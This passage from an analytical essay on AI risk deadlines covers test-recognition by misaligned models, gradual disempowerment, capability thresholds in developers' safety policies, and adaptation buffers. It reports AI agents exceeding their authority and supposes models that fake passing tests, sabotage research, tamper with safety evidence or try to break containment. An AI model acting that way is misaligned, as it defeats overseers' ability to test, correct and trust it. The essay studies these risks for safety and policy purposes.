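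Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognises the test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model is misaligned, and aligned models always pass. If a misaligned model passes only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment from 30% to about 8%. If a misaligned model usually recognises the test and therefore passes 80% of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to about 26%. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because a model that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

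Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. This is good evidence for the first half of G3, because the tests gave OpenAI feedback before the model reached the public, and the company acted on it despite the commercial cost.

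As the continuous view predicts, the later model's fault was also familiar. It resembled the summer's incidents, in which agents had exceeded their authority. But this is evidence against the second half of G3, because OpenAI had known about the problem for about two months and had paused some training to improve its safeguards, yet still hadn't corrected it well enough to release the model. The decision kept that model from customers but didn't provide a way to make the next one stay within its limits.

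Correction also depends on whether people recognise that a result is serious. Yudkowsky doubts that early warnings would cause the dramatic response that many safety researchers imagine. He cites Covid, when rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories after vaccinating most of their own people, and regulators kept to their usual pace. OpenAI responded much faster to the Hugging Face attack, but that attack was a conspicuous failure with an identifiable victim.

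Smooth progress may produce fewer failures of that kind. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* accepts that continuous progress lets researchers experiment with weaker systems first, but suggests that they may take each small step without carefully evaluating its risks. An obvious threshold, such as setting off the first atomic bomb, gives people a definite occasion to stop and check. If each new model is only slightly harder to control than the one its developers have already accepted, they may never see a result alarming enough to make them stop.

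## Gradual losses that cannot be reversed

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Slow harm gives them time to respond, as premise G3 requires, but AI might weaken their ability to respond as it spreads. Kokotajlo's example is AI that becomes too profitable to restrict. There can then be a point of no return even if all the harm comes from deployment and deployment is slow.

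### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Decisive risk comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society over time, until it collapses after a shock that a healthier society would have survived.

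People usually treat smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, as problems for AI ethics rather than as existential risks. Kasirzadeh argues that these harms can combine because economic, political and military systems depend on one another. A disturbance in one system spreads to the others and may return stronger, and each round leaves society less able to correct the next disturbance.

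Her illustration takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. A cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash and distrustful populations riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

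A simultaneous attack on three continents' electricity would be a disaster for any society, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier erosion contributed. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the rapid global disruption from Covid-19. But Covid is better evidence that harm can spread quickly than that people can't recover from it. She doesn't estimate how likely an accumulative catastrophe is, and calls for computer simulations to develop the idea.

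### Getting what people measure

Christiano described a quieter loss in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can test many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because that can't be measured quickly. He argues that as AI makes trial and error more powerful, easily measured goals will increasingly determine what happens.

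Police forces, for example, might eventually reduce reported crime by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Companies might increase profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Later, the system would be too complex for people to fix by their own reasoning, and the AI they used to fix it would also be pursuing something easy to measure.

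Christiano thinks there might never be a definite point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the situation was good. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview with AXRP (2021), he compared AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people had delegated all their work. By then people would have no alternative to the system, and it could stop them from undoing the change.

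But Christiano presents this as a result of failing to solve intent alignment, or getting AI systems to try to do what people want. His argument therefore supports a version of D4 in which people must solve alignment before society has delegated too much, even though delegation happens gradually. The second part of his essay describes a more sudden breakdown, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating when people can't recover.

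### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improved in small steps and no AI system deliberately sought power.

The argument begins with why institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Institutions also have to take some account of people's needs because they depend on workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

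Firms produce what people need because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60% for more than a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, less money goes to workers and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to competitors that don't.

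The process could begin before AI is good enough to do the work, because people and firms may stop investing in skills they expect it to replace. It might also look harmless at first. In a simplified model Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete.

Culture also depends on people, since ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology that destroys its followers' communities tends to disappear with them, which limits the damage it can do. AI could weaken this limit by creating and spreading ideas itself. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality called Sydney, and users posted their conversations with it online. The posts entered the training data of later models, and even other companies' models can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

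Governments need people's taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can be less responsive to its citizens because it depends less on taxing them. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and army, and they might refuse an order or let the regime fall. An automated force might remove that check. The oil comparison is limited because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so it is evidence of what happens when citizens have less bargaining power, but not when they have almost none.

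People might try to use one institution to repair another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could still buy things, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The losses might become irreversible because people normally undo harm through elections, strikes and protests, and each loss makes these methods less effective.

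In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or other necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

"Gradual" here means only that there is no sudden takeover. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the argument, points out that the process might still take only a few years.

### A model of damage and repair

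A slow process can have an early deadline. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2002 warning that this kind of erosion might take a long time, but that near-term choices could make it inevitable. The model below is another original illustration with invented numbers. In it, damage builds up and people partly repair it, but there is no random catastrophe as there was in the earlier model of gradual adoption.

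Suppose AI causes 1 unit of damage to society each year, and society repairs a fraction r of the existing damage each year. If damage ever exceeds 8 units, the loss is permanent. Damage D then changes at the rate

dD/dt = 1 − rD.

Starting from zero, damage after t years is

D = (1 − e^(−rt))/r.

Repairs increase as damage builds up, until they balance the new damage at a level of 1/r.

| Fraction of damage repaired each year | Level that damage approaches | When damage passes 8 units |
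|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | After 8 years |
| 5% | 20 | After about 10 years |
| 10% | 10 | After about 16 years |
| 12% | 8.3 | After about 27 years |
| 15% | 6.7 | Never |

There is a deadline only if society repairs less than 12.5% of the damage a year. The process is equally smooth in either case. At a repair rate of 10%, damage is 7.8 units in year 15 and 8.2 in year 17. Raising the rate to 15% in year 15 would make damage begin to fall towards 6.7, but doing so in year 17 would be too late.

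People would have trouble telling which case they were in. In year 5, damage is 3.9 units with 10% repair and 3.5 with 15%, and a rough measurement could easily miss the difference. The trend might also be falsely reassuring. With 10% repair, damage grows by almost a full unit in the first year but only about 0.2 in year 16, so society would seem to be getting the problem under control just before the loss became permanent.

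Slower diffusion helps more here than in the adoption model, where it only postponed the effective deadline. If it reduced new damage to less than 0.8 units a year, a society that repaired 10% would never reach the threshold, and the critics would be right that gradual diffusion removes the deadline. But a society that repaired 15% would eventually cross the threshold if new damage rose above 1.2 units a year and stayed there.

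The model can also include the kind of shock that Kasirzadeh describes. With 15% repair, a shock that adds 1.5 units in year 5 raises damage only to about 5, and society recovers. From about year 25, the same shock pushes damage past 8. If such a shock has a 2% chance each year, the chance of at least one in the following fifty years is about 64%. Society then has no fixed deadline, but it remains at risk because it never repaired the underlying damage.

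The model assumes that a permanent loss is possible, so it can't be evidence that one is. Real societies don't have a single quantity of damage, and nobody knows where a threshold would be. The model is useful because it shows that the two sides would need to measure how fast damage arrives compared with how fast people repair it.

### Whether people would push back

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect large systemic harms from AI, including mass job losses in some occupations, rising inequality, concentration of power, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance. If AI is a normal technology, they consider these harms more important than catastrophic misalignment. They see their concerns as roughly similar to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but think her account depends too much on attackers. They worry instead about people and organisations using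 AI to advance their own interests, and judge the resulting harms "unlikely to be existential, but … still extremely serious".

Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and helped produce socialism in response. It is good evidence that societies can react to a disruptive technology. But factory owners still needed workers, which gave workers much of their power. The precedent is therefore weakest on the point Kulveit and colleagues consider new, that AI could make human workers unnecessary.

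Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out most of this resistance. He reads their scenarios as containing only feedback that makes the risk worse, while the public stays passive. He points to the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to modern examples such as Hollywood writers, who went on strike and demanded rules on AI in 2023. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to develop differently, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

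This is a serious gap in the scenarios, although Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and expect AI-equipped security forces to make it less effective. They also worry that if some countries limited AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be those whose citizens had lost the most influence. Jedlička's historical cases don't all show that repair works, either. The direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he thinks a backlash against AI could itself cause severe disruption.

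*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes how institutions' delegation to AI could become irreversible. Officials come to regard human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more of it to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the AI's decisions. This is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis about advanced AI.

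The result of the damage-and-repair model depends heavily on which side is right. If a society starts by repairing 15% of the damage a year, but each unit of damage removes a twentieth of that original ability, damage passes the threshold of 8 after about 16 and a half years instead of levelling off at 6.7. If another society starts at only 10%, but people respond to harm so that each unit of damage adds a twentieth of the original repair rate, damage levels off at about 7.3, below the threshold.

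Sceptics can accept that people might hand over a great deal to AI and still doubt that the result would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI alone doesn't meet the second condition. People depend on electricity, for example, but still decide how to regulate it.

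*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge. A takeover by AI systems, or by a few people using them, might not be noticed until it was too late to stop, but a slow decline should leave more time. The post guesses that such a decline is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues quote a far more pessimistic estimate from the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. Neither figure comes from data, so the gap mostly reflects different intuitions about whether people would respond.

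### How capable AI would have to be

The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on AI replacing people in almost every role that gives them influence. The evidence so far shows adoption well short of that. If AI only makes workers more productive, institutions will still need them.

If people remain a bottleneck until strong AGI, as *AI 2027* forecasts, the most extreme losses would begin only after AI had passed a very high capability threshold. By then, the world would already face the dangers of powerful misaligned systems, and gradual disempowerment might not be its most urgent problem.

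But some losses might not require AI to do every job. A government could automate surveillance and much of its police force while still needing human nurses and builders. Those workers could strike, but the government would find it easier to break up a protest. The level of AI required therefore depends on which roles give people their power.

### Attempts at measurement

To detect whether people are losing influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Their other suggestions include measuring how much popular culture AI creates and how complex legislation is, which would indicate whether people can still understand it. They don't know what value of any measure would indicate a tipping point and list finding such thresholds as a problem for future research.

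*Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, measures something narrower. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a strong potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

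Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations on which users gave feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't identify the cause, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users rated these cases more highly than average, so a company that trained its models to please users might make the problem worse. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could see only single conversations, not what people did afterwards.

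These results are about individuals, and a society could lose political influence even if every conversation with AI were helpful. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two might be connected. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if those teams' work no longer reflects human values, important institutions may drift away from those values too. They don't count every lost skill as disempowerment, since someone who can navigate by GPS but not by the stars can still go where they want.

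*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a formal index for one person: what they could originally have achieved without an AI adviser, minus what they can expect to achieve after relying on it, both judged by their original goals. The model covers people who keep their goals but become less able to pursue them. It leaves out advisers that change a person's goals, which would be harder to detect because the person might be satisfied.

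Measuring the decline early enough to act may be difficult even in a single field. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control over military systems might go unnoticed until people had given up their authority. It suggests that repeated measurements could reveal the trend before the worst effects, but says researchers first need to formally define what to measure.

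None of this work measures r, the rate of repair. Researchers could estimate it by recording how often institutions take a task back from AI after something goes wrong, and how long that takes. If reversals became rarer or slower while AI use grew, that would be better evidence of a coming point of no return than the amount of use alone.

### Whether alignment would prevent the loss

A company's AI can be perfectly aligned and still help the company replace workers, lobby against regulation and outcompete firms that keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough. Their scenario could happen even after alignment had succeeded, unlike Christiano's, which results from a failure of alignment.

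Critics have two good replies. Robert Wiblin raised the first in an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. If people own and operate all the AI systems, they also receive the profits, so their income shouldn't fall. This is true for people who own enough, but anyone who lives mainly on wages would need the state or the owners to share the gains. Ownership also may not protect people's influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

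The other reply is that aligned AI would help people avoid the problem. An honest AI adviser could warn its user where current trends were leading. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that failing to do so might even be a serious mistake. On this view, giving up direct control isn't necessarily a loss if people get the outcomes they want.

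But good advice to each person doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own aligned AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or find more sophisticated ways to threaten one another. He said he was uncertain and that his view depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

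If Kulveit and colleagues are right, there could be a deadline for reforming institutions, and alignment research alone wouldn't be enough to meet it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this "Phase 2", the problem that remains after people have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly places much of the work outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts them and making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

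Better alignment might even speed up the process. Organisations keep people in charge partly because AI systems make mistakes and don't always follow instructions, so they will have less reason to as the systems become more reliable. Kulveit and colleagues point out that successfully controlled AI would appeal to governments because, unlike human officials, it wouldn't challenge authority out of personal conviction. An army of perfectly obedient AI systems would be aligned with whoever commanded it and would have no human soldiers who could refuse an order.

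## Many deadlines in place of one

Reforming institutions and aligning AI systems may have different deadlines, and each dangerous AI capability could have its own. AI companies already treat these capabilities separately. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon needs some safeguards, a model that can break into well-protected computers needs others, and the two abilities may appear years apart. On this approach, D4 becomes the more modest claim that the safeguards against each capability must be ready before that capability can do serious harm. This version is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that no single milestone matters, but it still implies a series of deadlines that people can miss.

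### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. In September 2023, Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy on "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company would have to add stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted a way to deal with risks that didn't exist when it wrote the policy but might emerge quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

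The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What AI systems could do | What a developer should argue convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
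| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Even well-funded teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe | The systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

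The last column contains Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic asks for arguments instead of fixed lists of controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid. Its own plans are more specific and, for known weapons, include filters on what the model reads and writes, limits on who can bypass the filters, and payments to people who find ways around them.

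Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had passed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, so a model can be past one deadline but not another.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model with High capability needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI therefore doesn't accept a strict version of G1 for its most dangerous models. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

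METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards against it are ready. A company that keeps this commitment loses time and money if it misses the deadline, but it doesn't cause a catastrophe, whereas missing Yudkowsky's deadline would kill everyone.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This was the company's first test of that level, and the evaluations behind the announcement were only a few days old.

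OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then required its strictest security for all work with Astra, and automated monitoring whenever the model used tools. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

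OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later, 27 days after the first warning, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections.

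The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did. But the framework requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI learned it might need them by testing a model it had already trained. On August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because they didn't meet the new security requirements. So some of the protection was probably late, even though OpenAI had it in place for the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, had noted that the company hadn't yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. To meet a deadline that falls during development, a company has to predict what its next model will be able to do and build the safeguards beforehand.

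### Adaptation buffers

A company's thresholds apply only to its own models, and other developers will usually be able to reproduce a capability later and more cheaply. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner distinguishes between two targets a policy might aim to control: the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, and a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models cost more and more to train, but the cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

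She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. A capability appears first in a few expensive systems, so people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare before it spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor treat diffusion as a reason to expect gradual harm, but in her account it sets the deadline for having defences ready.

The length of the buffer depends on two things. Let f be how long before a capability first appears people can clearly forecast it, and let l be the lag between its first appearance and its wide availability. If the defences take P months to build, they will be ready in time only if

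P ≤ f + l.

Recent estimates put l at less than a year for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The table shows how much warning defenders would need for different lags.

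| Time needed to build defences | Warning needed with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag | With a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | None | None |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months | None |
| 24 months | 20 months | 17 months | None |
| 36 months | 32 months | 29 months | 12 months |

Software companies can often repair a known flaw within weeks, so even a four-month lag may be useful to them. Building a new vaccine factory or replacing old hospital computers nationwide could take years, so that work would have to start long before the capability appears, based on forecasts. Some criminals may still be unable to use a capability when the measured lag ends, because the best open-weight models may need expensive hardware. But people who have a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, and they don't have to pay for its training.

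Publishing a model can give others a capability years before they could afford to train their own. Suppose a model with that capability costs $100 million to train at first, the cost falls tenfold each year, and a criminal group can spend $10,000. The group would have to wait four years to train such a model itself. If another developer published one after four months, the group would only need to run it.

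Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a new capability by months or years, which increases l, and researchers can get better at predicting which dangerous capabilities will come next, which increases f. In 2025, she thought people could already clearly foresee models that would help novices create known pathogens, so the time to prepare had begun. Her examples of preparation include stockpiling protective equipment, improving outbreak monitoring, and training critical infrastructure operators. She offers them as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

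### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to create a buffer. It gave selected organisations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

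The buffer was short. If the Institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag applies to this model, open-weight models would match its April abilities between August and November. Organisations that joined in the later expansion had less time than those that joined at the start, because attackers' progress wouldn't depend on when anyone joined.

By early September, about five months after the restricted release, OpenAI had released Astra, also a very capable model, to its customers. OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cyber tools, so attackers couldn't freely use everything it can do. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that this would also stop some agencies and businesses from using the tools to repair their own weaknesses. Keeping a tool from attackers gives defenders more time, but they can do less with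 that time if they can't use the tool either. Anthropic's approach of giving defenders access first avoids part of this problem, at least for the organisations it selects.

The number of organisations in the project measures access, not safety. A flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a repair and the software's users install it. A browser can update itself overnight, while a water company may run the same control software for decades. Slow adoption therefore makes P larger for the institutions that most need protection.

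The case is good evidence that a developer can hold back a capability for a few months and use the time for defence, but weaker evidence that a few months are enough. The delay also depended on the first company to reach the capability choosing to restrict it. A less careful company might have published the model straight away, with l close to zero.

### Thresholds that nobody can measure

A deadline is little use if developers can't tell when it has arrived. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because a model that knows biology may still be unable to help someone succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still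 ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are in.

The threshold for automated research has been just as troublesome. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. AI must now double the actual pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to a third of its old pace without help from AI, but AI tripled it. The pace would then be unchanged, and under the July revision the threshold wouldn't be crossed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is supposed to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. This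 is a sensible way to detect an explosion, but a company could come to depend almost entirely on AI for its research, with all the opportunities for sabotage that this creates, and still be below the threshold for automated research. The separate threshold for misaligned AI would have to cover that case.

Companies can respond to the measurement problem by acting before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic has added safeguards when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. Acting early makes a vague threshold much less dangerous. But a company that does so may take on the burden of safeguards it doesn't need, and Anthropic found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act too.

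### Deadlines that developers can move

Developers write these deadlines themselves and can rewrite them. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

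Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model (one past the threshold for automated research) in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and can't yet argue convincingly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own aren't as good. Neither covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to, even though people would most want that promise in a close race.

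Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective problem. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also concluded that some safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible without government help. One example is security against theft by the most capable states, which a RAND report judged "currently not possible".

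These difficulties are real, but every company in a race can make the same argument, and if they all do, none has a binding deadline. OpenAI had already moved in this direction. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had released a similar one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

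Voluntary thresholds have still had some effect. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against weapons misuse, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Having to publish a framework doesn't necessarily make a company stop at a threshold, though. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough.

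### Resilience or restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society harder to harm than try to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Toner mostly agrees, at least about misuse. She was responding to a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep terrorists from getting AI they could misuse by tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of dangerous models and building safeguards into AI systems.

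Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner all compare AI with nuclear weapons. In their essay on government intervention, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. It could be partly enforced because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which governments can track. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects permanent restrictions on a fixed level of AI capability to become more invasive and less effective in the same way.

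In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They think restrictions become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and point out that restrictions also block good uses. But they present adaptation as a complement to restrictions.

Toner similarly opposes trying to prevent access indefinitely but favours short delays, because they give people time to build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to costly government action is also weak when applied to a company that chooses to delay its own product for a few months. The disagreement is much sharper over whether governments should ban open-weight models or monitor who owns computer chips.

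Resilience is the better long-term goal if capabilities do spread within months, because repairs keep protecting a system after restrictions have failed. But it could still fail. Toner warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or that the defences might be too hard to build in time. She is pessimistic about how society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

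A simple calculation supports her concern. If a new dangerous capability appears every g months and each needs P months of preparation, society has to run about P/g defence projects at once. If preparation takes 18 months, a new capability every 18 months means one project at a time, while a new one every two months means nine, many of which would need the same experts and officials. Faster progress can therefore turn a manageable series of deadlines back into a race to prepare, even if no single capability is a sudden jump.

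Missing one deadline in the series may be survivable. With most cyberattacks, a failure would do damage but teach people how to do better next time, consistent with G3. With an engineered pandemic, one failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a series of ten deadlines would be much more dangerous than a single deadline with the same odds. If people had a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent deadlines, they would have only a 35% chance of meeting them all.

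### Whether the series covers misalignment

Toner says her argument is about misuse and doesn't apply to AI takeover. People have long experience adapting to technologies that give bad actors more powerful tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less optimistic that adaptation would work against takeover.

The formula for the buffer gives another reason. With misuse, a capability usually becomes much more dangerous when it spreads from a careful developer to a malicious user, and the lag before it spreads, l, gives defenders time to prepare. A misaligned system could be dangerous before it spreads to anyone. In that case l is zero, and defenders have only f, the warning before the capability appears. Better defences in the rest of society would still make a takeover harder.

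Company frameworks cover misalignment less fully than misuse. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cybersecurity was the only category in OpenAI's framework that triggered safeguards against misalignment. That is odd, because a model could deceive its developers or sabotage their research without being an exceptional hacker. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI accepted that it needed to go beyond the framework and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Government policy may have a similar gap. An article in Lawfare warns that a focus on deployment fails to address serious risks from companies' internal use of their models.

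Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. Under the policy, a developer might at first only have to argue that its models can't carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. As the risk grows, it would probably also need restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

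OpenAI has organised its safeguards in a similar way. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Alignment becomes more important as a model gains wider access, so alignment also has a series of deadlines under this plan, one for each increase in the access that people want to give a model.

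Having many deadlines makes alignment more manageable, because developers don't need a complete solution before they train anything. This staged approach works only while containment holds and the tests are informative. Defences against misuse can be specific to each capability, so a vaccine doesn't also have to protect against hacking. But if a model conceals its aims, the same fault could defeat the safety reviews at every stage.

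Anthropic anticipates an even harder version of this problem in its policy. Once AI systems can automate research, they may do much of the analysis that developers use to judge risk, and they may be good at manipulating evidence. Anthropic recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence.

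## What remains of the race

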